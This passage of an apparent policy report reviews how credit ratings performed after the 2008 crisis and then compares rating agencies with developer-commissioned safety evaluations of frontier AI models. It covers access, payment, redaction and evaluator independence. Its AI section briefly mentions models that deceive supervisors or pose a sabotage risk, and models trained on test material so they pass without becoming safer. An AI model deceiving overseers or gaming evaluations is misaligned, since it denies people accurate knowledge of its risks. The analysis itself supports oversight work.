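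| Missed defaults | 27.1% | 0% | 0% |
| False warnings | 41.5% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| Bonds downgraded more than three notches in a year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The ranking score is roughly the chance that a defaulted bond had a worse rating than a randomly chosen bond that did not default. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agencies also gave lower ratings further ahead of default during and after the crisis than before it.

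The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. deHaan counted each agency's rating of each bond separately, so a few companies with many bonds could account for most of the roughly 82 ratings that missed defaults before the crisis. When he used only new, changed and explicitly reaffirmed ratings, the ranking score rose less, from 0.900 to 0.961.

Although the two studies reach different conclusions, most of deHaan's tests also show lower ratings after the crisis for companies with similar finances. The studies conflict mainly over false warnings. In deHaan's adjusted results, the odds of a false warning were about 26% lower after the crisis than before it, while Dimitrov and colleagues found them 84% higher after the Act.

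The studies' different adjustments may explain part of their disagreement. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for the volatility of each company's share price, which rose sharply across the market in 2008. Agencies try to look past recessions, so they probably did not cut ratings in proportion. Relative to volatility, ratings from the crisis would then look generous and later ratings strict, even if the agencies' standards had not changed. DeHaan left volatility out of his main tests because including it would drop companies whose shares stopped trading before they defaulted. But he reports that most of his results hold with it included, and Dimitrov and colleagues say theirs hold after adjusting for the state of the economy, so the conflict is not fully resolved.

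One explanation for the weaker response to downgrades, offered by deHaan, is that investors lost trust in the agencies because of their mortgage ratings and came to distrust their corporate ratings too. After the crisis, interest rates on company loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to a rating. Fitch's ratings, which had attracted less blame, lost less influence than those of S&P and Moody's. Lenders began to use ratings more again from mid-2011. Damaged trust explains this pattern better than a decline in quality would, since Fitch's ratings were no more accurate than the others.

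One part of the Dodd-Frank Act may also have made ratings less informative, working against the Act's other reforms. It ended the rating agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, which restricts companies from sharing important information privately with selected outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that companies then gave the agencies less negative information in private, which made downgrades less timely.

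In *The Game Changer*, Huang, Svec and Wu (2021) studied companies near the boundary between investment grade and junk. When S&P and Moody's put a company on opposite sides of that boundary, a third rating, usually from Fitch, can determine how investors classify its bonds. After the Act, fewer companies near the boundary bought a third rating, and for those that did, the rating had much less effect on the interest rate investors demanded. This may be because ratings played a smaller role in regulation. A third rating can move a bond's price just by determining which rule applies, even if it adds little information about the borrower, so the weaker effect does not necessarily mean that Fitch's analysis got worse.

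An average for all corporate bonds may also hide changes in opposite directions. *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that the Act's effect on how much rating changes moved prices depended on the complexity of the asset.

The evidence suggests that corporate ratings became somewhat better at identifying weak companies, or at least no worse. But the Dodd-Frank Act cannot have caused most of the improvement that deHaan measured, because the ranking score had risen and missed defaults had disappeared a year before the Act passed. Earlier research that he cites found a similar improvement from 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy. Both episodes fit the model of Mathis and colleagues, in which an agency rebuilds trust after a scandal and may later exploit it.

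### Commercial mortgage securities

Rating shopping and catering continued in commercial mortgage securities, which pool loans on offices, shops, hotels and other business property. DBRS and Kroll took business from the three large agencies around 2013 and 2014, and some investors complained that the newcomers' ratings were too generous. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reports that when Moody's demanded larger cushions against losses in the riskiest securities, banks hired agencies with easier requirements.

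S&P also benefited from ratings shopping. It rated 75% of single-borrower deals in 2014, according to Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P*, while Moody's and Fitch required larger cushions for such deals. The article described shopping as systematic by then.

An agency that loses customers because it is strict has a reason to loosen its standards. After S&P returned to part of this market in 2016, Moody's proposed to let single-borrower deals carry more debt relative to the value of the property at each grade. It argued that few such deals had defaulted, which was a reasonable but incomplete justification. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reports that investors were increasingly concerned about an "arms race" between agencies, at a time when many thought lending standards were already poor.

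These press accounts rely partly on bankers and investors with money at stake, but academic work supports them. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones to structured securities sold after the crisis. The difference was largest for interest-only tranches, whose holders receive interest but no principal. The established agencies also became more generous in product types where the newcomers gained market share, and where issuers shopped around more for ratings. Flynn and Ghent call the evidence on market share suggestive, but it is still striking, because there was little extra fee income to win at the time and the established agencies had badly damaged reputations to repair.

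S&P's behaviour after it lost business provides a cleaner test. From July 2011 it won no work for more than a year on "fusion" deals, which mix large property loans with smaller ones. In *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, an early version of their study, Baghai and Becker (2016) compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches, so differences in loan quality could not affect the comparison.

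In the three and a half years before July 2011, S&P's ratings matched those of the other two agencies on every fusion tranche they rated together. Afterwards its ratings were a tenth of a notch higher on average, equivalent to one extra notch on one tranche in ten. Nearly all senior tranches get AAA from every agency, which leaves little room for disagreement. When Baghai and Becker excluded tranches that every agency had rated AAA, the difference grew to between a fifth and a quarter of a notch.

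S&P was more generous only on large deals and for issuers with a large market share. Its ratings of other commercial mortgage securities did not change relative to its rivals'. A general change of opinion about property would probably have affected those ratings too. Ratings shopping may explain part of the difference, because issuers that hired S&P only when its preliminary view was favourable would have produced a similar pattern. But shopping is unlikely to explain all of it, because S&P had also relaxed its published criteria in 2012.

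The effect was small, and Baghai and Becker acknowledge that this could mean commercial pressure has only a modest influence on ratings. However, they compared S&P with Moody's and Fitch. If Moody's and Fitch were also loosening their standards to compete with Kroll and DBRS, as Flynn and Ghent's results suggest, the comparison would not detect the decline in standards common to all three.

Some evidence suggests that ratings have improved since the boom. Chu and Rysman (2019) used a statistical model of competition between agencies to estimate how far the agencies distorted commercial mortgage ratings in favour of issuers. They found an important distortion before the crisis and a smaller one afterwards. This is compatible with the other studies, which show that the problem persisted but do not show that it remained as bad as in 2006.

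### Residential mortgages and the European rules

Residential mortgage ratings are harder to judge because private issuers sold few new securities for years after the crisis. *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (Van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022) compares different agencies' ratings of the same tranches in deals sold in the United States and the European Union between 2017 and 2020.

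The relationship between market share and ratings depended on which agencies were competing. Between Moody's and DBRS, the agency gaining share tended to give higher ratings on tranches they both rated. But when Moody's gained share, Kroll became more generous than Moody's. Kroll was also more lenient toward larger issuers, as would be expected if it were catering to them.

Van Breemen and colleagues conclude that agencies adjust their standards in response to competition. For Moody's and DBRS, the cause could also be ratings shopping, in which issuers send more deals to whichever agency is more generous at the time. Either explanation is bad for investors, but disagreement between agencies does not show which rating was wrong, and the study did not test the ratings against defaults.

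The findings are relevant to the European rules that require two ratings for a structured security and encourage issuers to consider small agencies. Van Breemen and colleagues doubt that more ratings or more agencies will be enough, and think regulators should instead make sure that competition and powerful issuers do not affect rating methods. But their sample combines European and American deals and begins four years after the EU adopted its rules. It can show that competitive pressure continued despite the rules, but not whether ratings would have been worse without them.

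### Company loans in the pandemic

Few collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), securities backed by company loans, defaulted after 2008. The pandemic tested how agencies would react when the loans suddenly became riskier. In *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, Griffin and Nickerson (2023) found that S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the loans but only 2% of the tranches by value between March and August 2020.

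Senior tranches are normally downgraded less often than the loans behind them, because the tranches below absorb losses first. But Griffin and Nickerson used S&P's method to calculate that the loan downgrades should have led to downgrades of about 27% of tranches. Under Moody's published guidance, about 9% of AAA tranches should have lost that rating, yet the agencies downgraded none of them.

Trading by CLO managers explains part of the difference. They replaced weaker loans with ones that were safer or would be repaid sooner. Still, among 394 deals that reported the results of S&P's own test, 12.5% had a AAA tranche that failed it in June 2020, and 8% did in August. Without the managers' trades, the August figure would have been nearly 19%. S&P must therefore have relied on considerations outside its model, as it had when it adjusted CDO ratings before 2008.

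The agencies may have had good reasons to avoid downgrades. The Federal Reserve had stepped in to support company debt, and applying the model rigidly might have forced pension funds and insurers to sell needlessly. The agencies also had commercial reasons, since downgrades would have raised doubts about other senior CLO ratings and hurt demand for new deals. Griffin and Nickerson could not determine the motive because the agencies did not clearly explain their reasoning.

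CLO defaults stayed low after the pandemic, so keeping the senior ratings steady turned out well for investors. This supports the view that the AAA tranches were strong. It is weaker evidence that the agencies' process was sound, because they reacted quickly to risk in the loans but didn't change the tranche ratings. A rescue also ended the slump early, so it is impossible to know how the tranches would have performed in a longer slump.

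### Defaults and downgrades since 2010

In the latest figures, commercial mortgage securities performed much worse than other structured securities. S&P Global China Ratings (2025) reports S&P's 2024 default rates as 1.4% for American commercial mortgage securities and 3.4% for European ones, a much smaller group. Downgrades of the American securities also exceeded their long-run average of 12.0% a year, which happened in no other category. American asset-backed securities, such as those backed by car loans, had a default rate of only 0.4% even in 2023, when there were some problems with student loans and manufactured homes. European asset-backed securities had no defaults in five years.

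These yearly figures can include securities sold before 2010. The record of Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) is useful because the firm began publishing ratings only after the crisis. KBRA reports that between 2011 and 2025 its junk ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of its investment-grade ratings. Its structured-finance defaults came mainly from commercial mortgages. The large ratio is good evidence that the ratings separated riskier debt from safer debt, but it does not measure how often either group defaulted. Rates of 9% and 0.5% would give the same ratio as rates of 72% and 4%. A ten-year record also covers only ratings that existed by 2015, so it leaves out most of the period in which KBRA became a leader in mortgage securities.

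The commercial mortgage losses do not prove that earlier ratings were inflated. Interest rates rose quickly from 2022, and demand for offices fell after the pandemic. Few people had predicted either change when agencies rated the deals. In a study of 13 years of its commercial mortgage ratings, KBRA blames such shocks for a higher level of negative rating actions in the last four years. As with house prices in 2007, an honest agency could have missed the shock, but insisting on larger cushions against losses would have protected investors better.

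Securities backed by a single loan are especially vulnerable to default because no other loans can offset the loss. *Rating agencies give high marks to bonds financing defaulted properties* describes a $75 million bond secured on one office building. S&P and DBRS still rated it AAA when the firm administering the loan moved to declare the borrower in default. The rating was not necessarily wrong, since investors may get all their money back if the building is worth enough. But it depended on a recent and reliable estimate of the building's value, at a time when offices were hard to sell.

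Low losses can also be misleading. Some CLOs hold commercial property loans instead of ordinary company loans. Moody's, Kroll and DBRS competed to rate these CLOs. *How Ratings Agencies Inflate Credit Ratings to Get Deals Fees* (Richter, 2020), a blog post drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that agencies changed their criteria to win this business. Sales of these CLOs grew from less than $1 billion in 2012 to $21.4 billion in 2019.

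The firms that arrange these CLOs keep all the riskiest tranches, and they sometimes buy troubled loans out of the pool at full price. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) found that these purchases contributed to the securities' returns. A senior tranche may therefore have a perfect record even if the agency underestimated the risk of the loans, because the arranger absorbed the losses. If arrangers ran short of cash in a slump, the purchases could stop just when investors needed them.

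### The difficulty of crediting the reforms

Even where ratings clearly improved, it is hard to say which change was responsible. The Dodd-Frank Act's liability provisions took effect in July 2010, American bank regulators removed ratings from their rules in 2012 and 2013, and the SEC's main conduct rules applied only from 2015. European reforms, large settlements and intense public criticism came in the same years. A comparison of ratings before and after July 2010 therefore combines the effects of the new liability rules, the agencies' expectations of other rules and the economic recovery.

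Safer securities can also make an agency's ratings look more accurate when its methods haven't changed. Suppose an agency gives AAA to any mortgage tranche that loses money only if losses on the pool exceed 20%. The tranche fails if careless lending and a slump cause losses of 25%, but survives if lenders become more careful and the next slump causes losses of 12%.

The cushions protecting AAA tranches also grew. In Griffin and Nickerson's sample of CLOs sold from 2014 to 2019, AAA tranches averaged 61% of each deal, down from about 70% before the crisis, so the share absorbing losses before them rose from about 30% to 39%. Stricter rating methods may have contributed, which would be an improvement by the agencies. But S&P had announced changes to its methods for CDOs and residential mortgage securities in 2009, before the Dodd-Frank Act passed, and investors who had lost money in the crisis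 had reason to demand more protection.

Dimitrov and colleagues left structured securities out of their study for similar reasons. The private market for new residential mortgage securities had collapsed, the Federal Reserve was heavily involved in the mortgage market, and the government had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Any change in the ratings could have come from these events.

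The best comparison would be with similar ratings that the reforms did not touch, but the same few agencies rate most bonds on both continents, and the reforms applied to nearly all their ratings. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) instead compared rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Act, companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment more than the unrated companies did, apparently because they feared a further downgrade. This is evidence that stricter ratings had a downside, but the comparison cannot show whether ratings became more accurate, because unrated companies have no ratings to compare.

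Comparing types of debt avoids part of the problem, because the American conduct rules, examinations and fines covered both corporate and structured ratings. Corporate ratings held steady or improved, and their worst defects were never as serious as those of structured ratings. In commercial mortgage securities, arrangers could still avoid a strict agency, and S&P still became more generous when it needed their business. The shared rules cannot explain this difference. A better explanation is that large arrangers have leverage over agencies that most companies selling ordinary bonds lack.

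## What the record suggests for AI evaluations paid for by developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, increasingly let outside organisations assess how safe those models are. A developer usually chooses its own assessor, as a bond issuer chooses its rating agency, and sometimes pays it. The developer also decides how much the assessor can see, so an assessor can depend on a developer without taking any of its money.

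### Who selects, pays and publishes

Outside evaluators test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a confidential contract, negotiated case by case, under which testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks. The developer can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what gets published. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes for AI safety and three private groups as testers of its model o3. It said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide which findings to include.

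In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun this work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions the six METR staff publish. But it can require some redactions, and it supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

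METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Other evaluators take fees. Brundage and colleagues find that such organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its other main embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it announced the deal and said that pooled or government funding would be better.

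OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed because OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise but considers the four groups credible and their investigations valuable.

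### Access as a form of payment

In the catering model, a strict rating agency risks losing its fee. A strict evaluator that charges nothing still risks losing access to the leading companies, and its research, recruiting and appeal to donors may all depend on that access. If losing one developer's cooperation would cost a nonprofit $2 million in donations, it has four times as much at stake as the agency in the earlier example, which risked a $0.5 million fee.

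Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that because developers take part voluntarily, evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has over it.

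METR's published work counts against the harshest version of this criticism. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR still received its deeper access in October, so criticism does not automatically end the relationship. But one strict evaluator does not show how the others behave, and outsiders cannot count the findings an evaluator softened before publication.

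Redactions are a more visible limit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as they would with a private letter rating.

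METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed whether the redactions were justified. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work at OpenAI. These rights place little burden on developers and let readers discount a report whose author saw only part of the evidence.

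### What papers on AI auditing take from credit ratings

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who can shop around will reward lenient evaluators with repeat business, and that this issuer-pays model has already failed once, in credit ratings. It proposes that the law require companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose a qualified evaluator for each assessment and pay it from the fund.

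Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that set out their questions, their methods and the evidence they needed, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the replacement. The evaluator would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

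Most AAA tranches of CDOs had two ratings, and the agencies seem to have matched each other's leniency. It is therefore too simple to explain 2008 by saying that a bank took its securities to another agency whenever the first one refused a AAA. Similarly, if a developer hires several evaluators who all want to be hired again, they may provide less protection than one would expect from their number. The proposed fund would deal with this better than a rule requiring two evaluators, because the developer would no longer choose its evaluators.

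Brundage and colleagues compare AI evaluation with financial auditing, which they say degenerated into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none because so little evidence exists. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer that must pay for the harm a model causes has good reason to want an accurate assessment. Life insurers that buy privately rated bonds, however, benefit from generous ratings, which reduce the capital they need.

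Both papers cite the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and charges those companies compulsory fees. It is a useful precedent for inspecting evaluators, but copying it would leave the main conflict of interest in place, because American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Several contributors to the two papers also work for organisations that carry out evaluations or could gain if the law required them, so their enthusiasm for a larger market deserves some caution.

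### How far the comparison holds

| | Mortgage ratings before 2008 | Frontier AI evaluations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The arranger | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The arranger | Donors, governments or the developer |
| Main clients | About a dozen arrangers | A handful of developers |
| Sale without an assessment | Difficult | Usually possible |
| Legal benefit of a good result | Lower capital requirements and more eligible buyers | Little so far |
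| Record for judging assessors | Defaults on thousands of securities | A few serious incidents |

AI evaluators resemble rating agencies most closely in having few clients. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its revenue from each, twice the SEC's threshold for rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. A revenue limit would also miss large firms. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would equal only about 1.4% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The managers of the evaluation unit could still badly want to keep the client, as the heads of mortgage ratings groups did.

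Developers can also adjust a product to suit a test, as arrangers did with pools of mortgages. A model trained on the evaluators' test material may pass without becoming safer. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers often decline to guarantee that they will not train models on this material.

Critics of comparing AI evaluations to credit ratings have a reasonable case. An arranger needed a AAA rating to sell its senior tranche, but a developer that dislikes strict evaluators can usually release a model without hiring one. This weakens demand for lenient evaluations, but it also makes it easier for the developer to avoid scrutiny altogether. Evaluations are also usually long reports about particular dangers, whereas a credit rating is a single grade that thousands of investors build into their rules. Finally, an arranger could sell its securities and leave the losses to others. A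 developer has some reason to learn the truth about its models because it runs them internally.

A more basic objection is that incentives may not be the main problem. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) examines whether agencies rating CDOs before the crisis knew enough to achieve the precision that a AAA rating implied. If sound and unsound securities look nearly alike when they are rated, even honest agencies will confuse them. AI tests have a similar limit. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 60% of those models while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. A model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, regardless of who paid for the test.

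Better access may raise that 60%. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose from problems much earlier in development. If so, an evaluator paid by the developer, with access to the whole development process, could learn more than an independent one who sees only the finished model. This is probably the strongest argument for developer funding at present, because only the developer can grant that access.

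Developers can also provide substantial funding. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, about twice the £66 million annual budget that Brundage and colleagues report for Britain's AI Security Institute. Developer funding avoids the free-riding problem that kept investor-paid rating agencies small. Ordinary corporate bond ratings show that payment by the assessed firm can work tolerably for decades, but the agencies had thousands of corporate clients and a long record of defaults, both of which AI evaluators lack.

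The missing record is hard to replace. Suppose an evaluator calls ten models low-risk, meaning that each has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. If the evaluator is right, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will cause one. If the true risk is five times as high, that chance is still about 60%, so a clean record is weak evidence of the evaluator's skill. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their staff, by slipping simulated cases into routine work. A regulator could, for instance, plant a known flaw in a model and see which evaluators found it. That would give quicker evidence of accuracy than rating agencies ever had for mortgage securities.

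### Which reforms might carry over

If evaluators are lenient because developers choose them, the most direct remedy is to have a third party assign them, but this would do little unless the law also guaranteed evaluators access. Otherwise, a developer could give an unwelcome evaluator a slow connection and incomplete documents. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an arbitration body settle disputes over access and letting evaluators publish a finding of "insufficient evidence" so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

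Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, so a lottery would draw from a very small pool, as the Franken-Wicker scheme would have done. Assigning an evaluator to each company for a fixed period may work better than assigning one to each model, since leading developers release a new model about every two months. Fixed terms would also weaken the link between a verdict and a particular launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already assesses companies on a schedule independent of model releases.

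Publishing every commissioned evaluation would help even if developers still chose and paid the evaluators. Suppose a developer hires four evaluators, each with a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw, and their errors are independent. There is a 76% chance that at least one misses the flaw, and the developer could publish only that report. If all four reports were published, the flaw would go unreported only if every evaluator missed it, which has a less than 1% chance of happening. A public register could list each evaluation before it begins, so that readers would notice a missing report. Details that could help an attacker would have to stay secret, but the register could still show who did each evaluation, what it covered and its overall conclusion.

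The American rule that separates rating analysts from sales staff could be adapted for AI evaluators, but the conflict of interest in AI extends beyond the evaluation fee. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may not want to alarm its customers about a model they use. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Such a ban would also need rules on analysts' pay and promotion, as at rating agencies.

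Legislators have already begun to give evaluations legal force. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly audits by financially independent auditors. In Connecticut, companies that pass a review under a pilot scheme can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Illinois's requirement creates work for strict and lenient auditors alike, but Connecticut's benefit for passing makes a favourable result worth paying for, as capital rules did for AAA ratings. Connecticut's approach therefore needs stronger protection against developers choosing their own evaluators.

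Liability could discourage lenient evaluations, but when Congress imposed it abruptly on rating agencies, they withheld their consent and the SEC gave way. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that if one lawsuit could ruin small evaluators, they would turn down the riskiest models. They favour limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice. A federal draft bill from June 2026 goes further and would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so careless evaluators would face little legal risk.
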